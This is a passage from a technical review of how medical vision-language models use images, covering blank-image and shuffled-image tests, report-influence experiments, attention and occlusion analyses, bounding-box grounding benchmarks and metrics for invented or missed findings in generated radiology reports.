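Felizzi and colleagues present GPT-4o's 27.9-point drop as the strongest evidence of dependence on the image, but they also write that the drop was largely due to GPT-4o refusing to answer. On a question about a bowel endoscopy, for example, it replied that it could not deduce anything from the image, and this counted as a wrong answer. As with the Japanese licensing questions in the previous section, a drop caused by refusals is weak evidence of how a model uses a real image.

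The other three drops are small and uncertain. One question is worth 1.7 points, and for each of these models the interval with images overlaps the interval without them. Scores near 80 percent with blank images still show that the questions, which were selected to require the image, depended on it much less than intended. GPT-4o, for example, correctly diagnosed a harmless growth without the photograph, from a case history that described a brown, rough, sharply bordered growth on a 73-year-old man. The examination may also have been in some models' training data, a possibility Felizzi and colleagues did not check.

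The explanations were less reliable than the scores, and even a correct answer to a blank image can come with a false account of how the model reached it. When GPT-5 mini received a blank image in place of an ECG, it described a slow heartbeat with the chambers out of step and chose the correct diagnosis. Gemini made up the brightness of the fluid in two brain scans, so it named the wrong type of scan.

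How the image is removed or replaced also affects the result. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5 percent of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions about findings when it had no image, but to none when it was given random noise or a photograph of a cat. For 1,562 of the cat pictures, Gemma 4 26B replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest". If a model answers "no" to any unfamiliar picture, it keeps all its correct "no" answers and loses all its correct "yes" answers, so its drop in accuracy when the image is replaced mostly reflects how many questions have "yes" as the right answer.

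Current commercial models handle an obviously blank image well if they don't have to answer. In November 2026, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, for *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. The instructions allowed the models to ask for a better image. When the researchers replaced 183 images with plain grey, every model asked for a better image and none reported the abnormality in the original. But when software erased only the abnormality from the same images, the models still reported it in 42 to 57 percent of cases.

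Some of these erasures left traces, as the later section on altered images explains. Still, a model can pass the blank-image test perfectly and report a finding based on its surroundings. The test can't detect this problem because turning the whole image grey removes the surroundings along with the finding.

### Training against similar images

The July follow-up by Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, compares five conditions: the right image, a grey one, a shuffled one, no image, and a "hard negative", which is an image that looks similar but has a different correct answer. The researchers also used hard negatives to train a new version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, called CORAL. Its reward for each training question is

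r = c + 0.5 d

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and d is 1 if the model gives a different answer for the hard negative. Giving the correct answer to both images earns 1, and changing it for the hard negative earns 1.5. A wrong answer that changes still earns 0.5.

Software selects each hard negative by finding the training image most similar to the original, as measured by CLIP, among those stored with a different answer. But that answer is to the other image's own question, which may differ from the original question. If the original question is whether there is a fracture and the other is which organ is shown, the stored answers differ even if neither image shows a fracture. Some pairs have a similarity of 1.00, so they may be the same picture with two different questions. In such cases the training rewards the model for changing an answer that should stay the same.

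The table shows the main results on the March study's 400 questions. The last column is 100 percent minus the percentage of unchanged answers that Zafar and colleagues report.

| Model | Right image | Grey | Shuffled | No image | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 39.8% |
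| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the original, with an interval from 0.75 to 12.5. It also gave fewer answers that were wrong with the matching image but correct with the shuffled one (6 percent, compared with 14 percent for the original). Zafar and colleagues call this the visual hallucination rate and argue that such cases are unlikely to arise by chance. But a model that guesses both times on a yes-or-no question has a one-in-four chance of producing such a case. The rate therefore falls when a model guesses less, even if it describes images no more truthfully.

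There is no good evidence that the training made CORAL's answers depend more on the image. The gap in accuracy between the right image and a shuffled one grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the interval for the increase includes zero. The drop in accuracy when the image was blanked hardly changed. Accuracy without any image rose by 16.3 points, more than twice the gain with images. Shuffling the image also changed fewer answers than before, even though the reward encourages changes. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this result is unfavourable.

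As with the earlier model on VQA-RAD, the answers that still changed were more often correct with the right image, at about 75 percent compared with 56 percent for the original model (calculated from the published figures). This improvement could come from ordinary training on medical questions. CORAL trained on material from three of the four test datasets, and only its 15-point gain on PMC-VQA has an interval that excludes zero. Comparing CORAL with a version trained the same way but without the second part of the reward would show what the hard negatives contributed.

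The two studies also describe "shuffled" images differently. In the March study the term means another patient's image, whereas the July study describes cutting the right image into squares and scrambling them. These are very different tests, since the scrambled pieces still come from the right patient and keep their colour and texture. Yet both studies report the same accuracies for all three older models, which would be very unlikely if the tests differed, so at least one description is probably wrong. The liver example supports the March description, but it remains unclear which kind of image CORAL received.

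In a separate test of older models on larger samples, replacing an image with its closest match lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical datasets and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The smaller drop may partly mean that the models use medical images less. But two chest X-rays that CLIP rates as nearly identical often warrant the same answer, and in those cases the swap wouldn't lower even a perfect reader's score.

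### Noticing that text and image do not match

All these tests use a model's answers to infer whether it used the image. Researchers can also check whether a model objects when the image plainly doesn't belong to the case. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, took 203 real orthopaedic cases and paired each written history with an image of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder MRI. They asked for a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, and counted a response as successful only if it pointed out the contradiction.

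Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 35.0 percent of cases, Llama 3.2 Vision in 15.3 percent, GPT-4o in 8.8 percent and Qwen2-VL in 1.0 percent. In a typical failure, a model diagnosed a torn knee ligament when given an image of a shoulder. All four models date from 2024 and have successors, so these rates don't describe current systems.

The model may have failed to recognize the shoulder, or it may have recognized it but followed the text because the request was for a diagnosis. Asking each model which joint the image shows would help distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues did find that the best models were generally poor at reading these images. They scored between 20 and 40 percent on multiple-choice questions with an image and no history, where guessing gives 20 percent. Either failure is dangerous because a mix-up between two patients' files would go unnoticed.

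### Reading a film together with its report

A written report influences a model even more directly than a case history, because it may already contain the answer. This matters for models that receive a patient's whole file. In September 2026, *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues) measured this effect with MedGemma-27B. In *PSF-Med* (2026), an earlier comparison with white images, this model had the highest agreement with its own text-only answers, at 84 to 89 percent depending on the type of question.

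The researchers used 3,199 chest X-ray cases from 293 patients in MIMIC-CXR. For each case they asked the model 14 yes-or-no questions, 13 about single findings and one about any acute finding, for a total of 44,786 trials. They then replaced the film and asked the same questions again. The new film nearly always came from the same patient on another date, usually months apart. In one half of the experiment, the model also read the report on the original film, and the researchers kept that report when they swapped the film.

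When the film changed, 4.26 percent of the answers changed with the report and 20.94 percent without it. The difference of 16.7 percentage points has an interval from 15.6 to 17.7, so small sample size is not a concern here as it was in the earlier studies. Tests with a smaller MedGemma, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and LLaVA-NeXT gave differences in the same direction.

The pooled figures average over large differences between findings. For pneumonia, the share of changed answers rose from 2.5 percent with the report to 33.2 percent without it. For tubes and other devices, it fell from 11.0 to 1.4 percent, because without the report the model answered yes to nearly every film. Removing the text can therefore make a model either more or less sensitive to the image.

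Even a perfect reader would change only a few answers, because two films of the same patient often show the same things. According to the labels, the correct answer changed in 9,347 of the 44,786 trials, or 20.9 percent. Without the report, the model changed its answer almost exactly as often, but not in the right trials. With a slightly different prompt, it changed 14.9 percent of its answers where the label changed and 17.7 percent where the label stayed the same.

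The labels may be part of the reason. A program called CheXpert extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and the study counts a finding as absent if the report leaves it out. A radiologist had labelled some of the reports by hand, and these labels agreed with the program's in 94 percent of cases. But no radiologist checked the films for the study, so this shows only that the labels mostly match the reports. The researchers also used an image classifier to estimate which films really differed. The model without the report changed 37 percent of its answers where the classifier predicted a change and 12 percent where it didn't. This suggests that some of the changes did follow the image, although the classifier is not very accurate and films that differ in one finding tend to differ in other ways too.

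Labels derived from reports also favour a model that reads the report. MedGemma-27B averaged 77.0 percent over "yes" and "no" cases with the report alone and 71.7 percent with the report and the film. A model loses points if it correctly reports something on the film that the radiologist left out, so the lower score does not show that the film misled the model. Following an expert's report can also be sensible, as Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out, but it becomes dangerous when the report is wrong, out of date or about another patient.

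Most of the report's effect seems to come from the sentences that contain the answer. In a version with one question per case, swapping the film changed 1.4 percent of answers with the full report and 10.3 percent without one. The share of changed answers was 8.2 percent with unrelated text of the same length and 3.1 percent with a single sentence stating the answer. When the researchers removed only the sentences about the finding in question, the share rose to 11.6 percent.

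Warning the model that the report might be wrong or might not describe this image, and telling it to answer from the image, hardly helped. The model changed 1.50 percent of its answers with the warning and 1.22 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the new film had a different label, the model's answer matched that label in only 8.5 percent of cases.

The film can affect the model even when its answer stays the same. In the 14-question version without an explicit instruction to answer yes or no, the swap changed the odds of "yes" against "no" by a factor of more than 1.6 in 32 percent of trials with the report, although only 4.7 percent of answers changed. The researchers measured the odds on the lowercase words, which the model almost never writes, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they fit the earlier example of the faint shadow and the effusion.

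Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blocked attention to the report to find out where in the network it takes effect. They chose one of the model's 62 layers and, from that layer through the last, stopped the question and answer tokens from attending to the report's tokens. If the necessary information from the report has already reached the question and answer tokens in earlier layers, the block should have no effect.

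The test covered 400 cases with one question each. Swapping the film changed 1.5 percent of answers with the report intact and 12.0 percent with no report. The swap changed 7.75 percent of answers when the block started at the first layer, 12.25 percent when it started at layer 20, and 2.0 percent when it started at layer 28. By layer 28, most of the relevant information had evidently passed from the report's tokens to later ones. Blocking any single layer had little effect, so the information doesn't all pass through a single layer.

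Blocking the question instead of the report also made answers change more often between layers 22 and 27. A model that can't access the question may change its answer for no good reason, so the researchers base their conclusion about the report only on blocks that start at layers 0 to 20. Blocking the report there removes a strong influence on the answer, but the model may still misread the film, so more changed answers don't mean better reading.

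## Measurements inside the model and tests of locating findings

The tests described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. With an open model, researchers can also record what happens inside it while it writes. The most common record is a heat map laid over the scan, which seems to show which part of the scan a sentence came from. The model can also give the location directly, as the coordinates of a box around the finding.

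### What an attention heat map shows

When a language model writes a word, it multiplies the value vector vⱼ of each earlier token by an attention weight aⱼ and adds up the results, as the encoder does with patches. A heat map shows the weights of the visual tokens, usually averaged over many layers, as colours over the image.

An attention map shows each token's weight but leaves out its value. Suppose one visual token has a weight of 0.9, and its value adds 0.1 per unit of weight to the score of the word "effusion". A second token has a weight of 0.1, and its value adds 5 per unit. The first token therefore adds 0.09 to the score and the second adds 0.5. The map shows the first token as nine times as bright, even though the second contributes more than five times as much.

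The position of a bright square can also be misleading, because self-attention in the encoder has already mixed information between patches. A word can receive image information indirectly, through a text token that received it at an earlier layer, much as information from a written report moved to later tokens in MedGemma-27B.

### Covering the patches one at a time

A more direct method is to cover one part of the image at a time and measure the effect on the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this in July 2026 with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. For most models, the researchers divided each film into 16 by 16 squares, filled one square at a time with grey, and calculated

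δ = m_original − m_covered

where m is the margin by which the model prefers its answer. A large positive δ means that the square supported the answer. They then compared the ranking of the squares by δ with their ranking by attention. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Model | Correlation of attention with δ | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Effect on the answer inside the box |
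|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma 4B, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, answers tended to depend slightly less on the squares that received more attention. The intervals all exclude zero, but the correlations are weak, and MedGemma's changed sign, to +0.06, on a second collection, VinDr-CXR. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a square's brightness about whether the answer depended on it.

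LLaVA-Rad has a positive correlation, but 99.1 percent of its answers were the same without any image, so the image had hardly any effect for the model's attention to match. LLaVA-Rad is built to write reports and may be poorly suited to short questions. A heat map is useful only if the model uses the image and the map marks the parts it uses.

MedGemma's answers depended more on the area the radiologist had marked than its heat map suggested. A heat map can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

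Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked whether attention falls inside the radiologist's box more than it would by chance. For MedGemma, the true box scored 3.7 percent, lower than a shifted copy of the box (4.2 percent), a box of random size (4.8 percent) and a box placed far away (5.2 percent). These controls are needed to judge whether an overlap is high or low, because any large box contains some attention.

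As a further control, the researchers applied the overlap tests to two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both passed, so the researchers conclude that the heat maps of vision-language models are at fault, not the tests. But the published scores show a smaller contrast than this conclusion suggests. For one classifier, 21 percent of the heat map fell inside the radiologists' outlines of the findings, the same share as for the best version of MedGemma. The weak correlations are better evidence against heat maps, and they don't depend on this comparison.

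The patch test can miss large findings. If a finding spans 20 squares, covering one leaves 19 visible, and the answer may hardly change even though it depends on the finding. A finding much smaller than a square can also be hard to detect.

Covering the whole box avoids the first problem. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model, and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box reduced the margin by 0.57 more than covering the random area did. On PadChest the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.10. The model thus relied on the marked region in VinDr-CXR but showed no clear sign of doing so in PadChest. The researchers suggest that VinDr-CXR's annotations are closer to what the model learned from. A hospital could not assume that either result would hold for its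 own films.

### How much attention the image receives

Researchers can also add up the attention that all the visual tokens receive. In September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, using MedGemma-4B and photographs of skin diseases. When the model named a disease directly, the visual tokens received 2.85 percent of its attention. When the researchers asked it to describe the image before deciding, the share rose to 3.98 percent, a relative gain of 40 percent. Across six kinds of medical image, describing first raised the share by 30 to 40 percent.

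The 2.85 percent does not establish that the model largely ignores the image when it answers directly, as Wang and colleagues infer, because a value with a small attention weight can still decide the answer, as in the effusion example. The share is also an average over 34 layers, and nearly all the attention to the image was in six of them. The rise when the model describes the image first is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers averaged over every word the model wrote, and most of those words belong to the description. The model may have attended to the image no more while writing the diagnosis itself than it did when answering directly.

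Their comparison of the encoder with the full model is stronger evidence. On its own, MedSigLIP, the encoder in MedGemma, can classify a photograph by comparing its vector for the image with its vectors for the disease names. Neither system received labelled examples from the test collections.

| Collection | MedGemma-4B | MedSigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| eSkinHealth | 13.4% | 26.5% |
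| Fitzpatrick17k | 16.7% | 28.4% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 46.9% | 55.4% |

The encoder was ahead of the full model by 10.3 points on average. Its output evidently contained information that could separate the diseases, but the full model failed to turn that information into the right name. The comparison doesn't show where the information was lost. It could have been in the averaging of the vectors, in the bridging module's matrix or in the language model.

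One experiment suggests that part of the problem is linking a disease's appearance to its name. Adding a short description of each disease's appearance to the list of options raised accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k from 16.7 to 24.0 percent. Accuracy fell to 12.7 percent when the researchers attached the descriptions to the wrong diseases, so the gain didn't come from the longer prompt. The model could match visible features to a description better than to a name alone.

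Wang and colleagues also hid the main lesion in 200 photographs. MedGemma declined to give a diagnosis for only 12 percent of them and usually named basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, for the rest. When it had to describe the lesion first, it declined for 72 percent. This is a large improvement, but asking for a description of the lesion also makes it easier to detect that the lesion is hidden. The researchers write that further controlled tests would be needed to show that the model causally relies on the image.

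### Similar attention, different answers

The weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ can change because the weights change or because the values do. In *Beyond Attention Maps* (November 2026), Zhao, Tang and colleagues separated the two using pairs of liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI scans. Each pair showed the same patient before and after an injection of contrast agent, which makes many tumours easier to see. The anatomy in each pair matches, so every visual token in one scan has a counterpart in the other.

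The researchers selected questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one. Its attention maps for the two scans had an average cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.74, where 1 means identical. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps have a positive similarity. If the weights in two unrelated maps were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their expected similarity would be about 0.75. Real attention is usually concentrated on fewer tokens, which lowers the similarity of unrelated maps. The figures therefore suggest some likeness, but they can't show that the model attended to the same places in both scans.

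In a more informative test, Zhao and colleagues ran the plain scan through the model but replaced either its attention weights or its visual values with those from the enhanced scan. For MedGemma-4B on liver CT, after fine-tuning on such questions, swapping in the attention weights raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points, and swapping in the values raised it by 57.8. The reverse swaps, from the plain scan into the enhanced one, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points for the weights and 32.1 for the values. Swapping the values also had the larger effect in Qwen3-VL, and in both models on the brain and breast scans.

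All the answers from the plain scans were wrong, so any disturbance that changed them could only help. Many must also have been close calls, since the enhanced values raised the average probability of the correct answer by only 3.7 points. We can therefore conclude little from the size of the gains, but swapping the values consistently had a larger effect than the other swap. This difference persisted for the opposite kind of question, which the model answered correctly only from the plain scan, and when random noise disturbed the weights.

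This makes sense because the weights determine how much the model takes from each place, while the values determine what it takes. A model may give the liver plenty of attention and still miss a tumour if the visual tokens there hardly differ from those of healthy tissue. In that case, a heat map would still look reassuring. The weights also matter, since swapping them alone corrected about a third of MedGemma's answers.

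### Reports that come with boxes

A box around a finding is easier to check than a heat map, because a radiologist can compare it with the film. *MAIRA-2* (2024) introduced a chest X-ray model from Microsoft that was the first to write whole reports with boxes around findings. Besides the frontal film, the model can use a side view, the previous film and report, and the reason for the examination. Its developers expected the boxes to help people verify the text.

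MAIRA-2 writes box coordinates as special tokens in its output. Models of this kind usually write a sentence and then its box, according to *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025). MAIRA-2 learned to do this from large private collections of images, sentences and boxes. A public collection, PadChest-GR, now provides reports with boxes that radiologists drew, and *Step-CoT* (2026) used 3,230 of its studies. A later model, MAIRA-X, writes more accurate reports than MAIRA-2, according to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025).

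The usual score for such a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

*CURE* (2026) prints a report by MAIRA-2 that can serve as an example. The model wrote that the aorta was tortuous (winding) and gave a box from 0.465 to 0.675 across the film and from 0.205 to 0.695 down it, as fractions of the film's width and height. The experts had marked an enlarged aorta from 0.55 to 0.69 across and from 0.23 to 0.39 down. The areas are

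predicted: 0.21 × 0.49 = 0.1029

expert's: 0.14 × 0.16 = 0.0224

overlap: 0.125 × 0.16 = 0.0200

so the IoU is 0.0200 / (0.1029 + 0.0224 − 0.0200) = 0.19. The model's box contains 89 percent of the expert's box, but it is more than four times as large, and the score falls accordingly. Many studies count a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Boxes help people check the findings a model reports, but not notice the ones it missed. For example, the same report describes the skeleton as unremarkable, although the experts had marked a rib fracture with two boxes. MAIRA-2 gave no box for the skeleton, so nothing on the film would draw a reader's attention to the error.

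MAIRA-2 can also take a phrase and draw a box around the place it describes. In a test on VinDr-CXR, it gave no box for 129 of 443 phrases, according to *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025). It did worse on this dataset than most of the other methods tested, perhaps partly because the X-rays and phrases were unlike those it was trained on.

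### Locating organs and lesions in SLAKE

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested localization separately from report writing in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* Their benchmark, first published in April 2026, turns bounding boxes from SLAKE into 418 requests such as "Locate the liver." As a baseline, they scored a fixed box at the centre of every image. The commercial results below come from runs in July 2026, and those models now have successors.

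| Model | Average IoU | Smallest quarter of targets | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Box at the centre | 0.10 | | |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 0.07 | | |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 0.05 | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with boxes | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

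GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the baseline of a box at the centre, while the two medical models scored below it. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no untrained model meaningfully beat this baseline is therefore wrong for GPT-5.5. Its boxes were still poor, since only 18 percent reached an IoU of 0.5, and it had almost no success on the smallest targets, which include lesions.

The coordinate format may account for part of MedGemma's low score. The benchmark required horizontal positions first, while the test described in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* required vertical positions first, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the first MedGemma scored about as low in Google's test on chest X-rays, so format is unlikely to be the main problem. The benchmark result doesn't apply to MedGemma 1.5, which did far better in Google's test.

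Some models confused left and right. When a request named a side, GPT-5.1 put the box in the wrong half of the image 75 percent of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 probably had a systematic error. Most scans show the patient's left on the right of the picture, so a model that takes "left" to mean the left of the picture will nearly always choose the wrong side.

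Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways on questions from SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy on closed SLAKE questions from 64.6 to 77.1 percent, but the model stopped giving boxes and replied to all 418 requests for one with words such as "Left Lung". The second version added requests for boxes but shuffled the boxes in the training data, so they carried no information about location. The model then gave a box every time, with an average IoU of 0.02, and its accuracy was 79.7 percent. The third version used 1,391 correct boxes, and the IoU rose to 0.39 with an accuracy of 78.4 percent.

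Nearly half of the images in the localization test had also appeared in training. On the rest, the trained model still scored 0.36, so memorization explains little of the gain. Whether the skill carries over to other collections is less certain. *LocAnyMed* (2026) presents a dedicated medical localizer and counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The localizer's F1 was 85.6 percent on the collections it was trained on and 33.6 percent on new ones. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, scored 30.2 and 29.1 percent on the same two groups.

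### Building training data from outlines

Few medical images come with both a correct box and a matching description. Hospitals have many reports without boxes, and researchers have many images in which experts outlined a structure but wrote only its name. *MedGround* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these outlines to produce 35,480 combinations of image, description and box. Software draws the tightest box around an outline and calculates its size and position. Because the outline already marks the region, the vision-language model doesn't have to find it and only writes a description that should single it out.

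Simple rules discard descriptions that contradict the outline, such as "small" for a large region. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks whether the description fits what is inside the box. Three trained annotators reviewed examples from the test set and accepted 78 percent of them by majority vote. Most of the rejected descriptions fitted more than one object, especially in microscope images full of similar cells.

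Training on this material improved nearly every score. MedGemma 1.5 4B's score rose from 16.6 to 71.9 out of 100 on ultrasound images from childbirth, and from 3.4 to 20.3 on CT scans of lungs with COVID-19. Before this training, it had scored no higher than the first MedGemma on either, so its earlier training with boxes on chest X-rays had not helped with other kinds of image.

A model could score well by learning where a structure usually lies. To test whether the model follows the description, Zhang and colleagues asked about two different targets in the same image and gave credit only if both boxes were right. On ultrasound, where the targets were the baby's head and the mother's pubic joint, MedGemma 1.5 got 0.9 percent of these pairs right without training, 18.6 percent after training with names only and 73.4 percent after training with descriptions. On lung CT, where the targets were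 patches of infection, the figures were 1.8, 5.3 and 8.7 percent. The ultrasound targets have fairly regular positions, while patches of infection can lie anywhere in the lungs.

### Why a correct box is not proof

Suppose a report contains the sentence "There is a small effusion on the left" with a correct box at the base of the left lung. Let h be the visual tokens, s the sentence and b the box. A model that writes the sentence first works with the probabilities

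p(s, b | h) = p(s | h) · p(b | s, h)

The first factor produces the sentence, and the second produces the box. The language prior can produce the sentence with little information from the image. Once the sentence contains the word "effusion", the model only has to find the base of the left lung, which is in much the same place on every film. Training can improve either factor without improving the other. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* points out that a separate program can add boxes to the output of any report writer, so the sentence and the box don't even have to come from the same model.

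Chen and colleagues' training experiment shows that a model can answer well without producing accurate boxes. The version trained on shuffled boxes answered about as well as the version trained on correct ones, although the boxes it produced were useless.

The models' answers also depend on more than what is inside the right box. When the researchers cropped images to the experts' boxes and asked 589 questions about organs and abnormalities, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the closed questions fell from 84.8 to 66.8 percent. Three other models lost between 0.9 and 11.5 percentage points. Cropping removed the surroundings, which can help identify an organ or its side, but it also made the images unusual for the models. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes lowered accuracy.

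In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) looked for influential visual tokens in general-purpose models, using photographs. They corrupted an image, restored one token at a time inside the encoder, and measured how much of the original result came back. In CLIP, the correlation between a token's influence and its IoU with the target was only 0.06. But IoU is a poor measure for single patches, because a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches has an IoU of only 0.05. The study's most striking example, an influential token with an IoU of 0.049, could be such a patch.

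To show that a model's statement depends on a region of the image, researchers have to change that region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (May 2026) did this with six open models, including both MedGemma versions, in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They took yes-or-no questions that a model had answered correctly and used an image editor to remove the finding from the box an expert had marked. They kept a case only if this edit changed the answer and an edit outside the box did not. In the remaining 1,880 cases, the answer demonstrably depended on the marked region.

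Even in these cases, the boxes the models gave when asked for their evidence had an average IoU with the expert's box of only 2 to 8 percent, depending on the collection. Attention maps did somewhat better, averaging 14 percent. Xiong and colleagues got 38 percent by blacking out named regions, such as the left lung or the heart, and choosing the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the answer. Their list of regions comes from one of the three test collections, where the method reached 54 percent. On VinDr-CXR, which has smaller boxes, it reached 15 percent.

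For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3 percent of the questions led to an answer that was correct and depended on the expert's region in this way. For Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on it, the share was 4.9 percent. These figures probably underestimate how often the models use the right region, because the editor may fail to remove a finding completely, and a finding such as an enlarged heart can leave signs outside its box.

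## Counts of invented and missed findings in generated reports

A full report contains many statements, and a model can err by inventing a finding or leaving one out. Researchers usually count both errors by comparing the model's report with a radiologist's report on the same scan. These counts measure how closely the findings match, but not how much the model relied on the image.

### How software compares two reports

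Suppose a radiologist writes: "There is a small left pleural effusion. The heart is normal in size. No pneumothorax." A model writes the same three sentences but puts the effusion on the right. A doctor who relied on the model's report could drain the wrong side of the chest.

The oldest measures count shared words. BLEU-2, which comes from machine translation, combines the share of the model's words that also occur in the radiologist's report with the share of its neighbouring word pairs that do. Here 14 of 15 words and 12 of 14 pairs match, so

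BLEU-2 = √(14/15 × 12/14) = 0.89

out of a possible 1. Now let another model write: "Minor fluid collection at the left lung base. Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. Pneumothorax absent." This report is correct, but it shares only four words and no word pairs with the radiologist's, so its BLEU-2 is 0.

Other measures extract the findings before comparing the reports. One compares the 14 CheXbert labels of the two reports, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *ReXrank*. The labels don't record the side, so the report with the wrong side gets a perfect score. RadGraph extracts clinical terms, including the side, and the relations between them, but "left" is only one term among several. According to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, RadGraph also matches findings poorly when the radiologists' reports are heavily structured.

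Newer measures give both reports to a language model and ask it to list the errors. One of them, GREEN, calculates

matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

If the judge counts the normal heart and the absent pneumothorax as matches and the wrong side as one error, the score is 2/3. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduced a measure that also weights errors by clinical urgency. The measure counts missed findings, invented findings and errors in eight attributes, such as location and severity, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *哈佛“刀尖考场”放榜！中国AI力压微软、谷歌，包揽四项冠军* (2026).

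| Measure | Wrong side, same words | Right side, other words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.89 | 0 |
| CheXbert labels | 1 | 1, if the software recognizes the wording |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1 |
| F1 for abnormal findings, with the side | 0 | 1 |

Researchers often check such measures on ReXVal, a set of 200 reports in which six radiologists marked the errors. *RadRef* (2026) points out that these are real reports about other patients, chosen because they scored highly on one of four automatic measures. A measure can therefore agree with the radiologists on ReXVal and still misjudge the errors that models typically make.

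Even a good measure can favorably rate a report that doesn't depend on the image. *RadMatch* (2026) compared several models with a fixed report of normal findings on 590 studies from IU-Xray, a public collection. The fixed report had an error score of 0.381, where lower is better. MAIRA-2 scored 0.369, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and three other models did worse than the fixed report. One of them, CheXOne, missed less (0.26 against 0.37) but invented much more (0.18 against 0.01). An empty report scored 0.646, so most of the fixed report's improvement over it came from stating what is usually true.

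### HalluCXR

The most detailed count so far is in *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, May 2026), which tested six models on 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, each model had to describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). Only a third of the 15,408 outputs are therefore descriptions like those in a report. One of the six, BiomedCLIP, doesn't write text and only selects labels that match the image. The other five models now have successors.

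Software searched each output for 12 abnormal findings and compared the results with labels extracted from the radiologist's report. It counted both invented and missed findings as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one such error.

| Model | Description | Yes-or-no question | Differential diagnosis | Normal films, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 7.6 |
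| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 54.0 |
| InternVL2 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 43.4 |

The 153 normal films have no listed findings to miss, so every error in the last column is an invention. Wang and Li conclude that five of the six models invent disease on normal films. But a differential diagnosis is supposed to include diseases the patient may not have, and the software apparently counted those as inventions.

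The published error rates combine all three requests, but they set a lower limit on the rate for descriptions alone. If a model's combined error rate on normal films is r percent, its rate for descriptions must be at least (3r − 200) percent, even if every answer to the other two requests was wrong. (This calculation is not in the study.) The limit is 67 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 12 percent for InternVL2 and 8 percent for LLaVA-NeXT. It is zero for GPT-5.1 and Qwen2-VL, so all their invented findings on normal films could have come from the other two requests.

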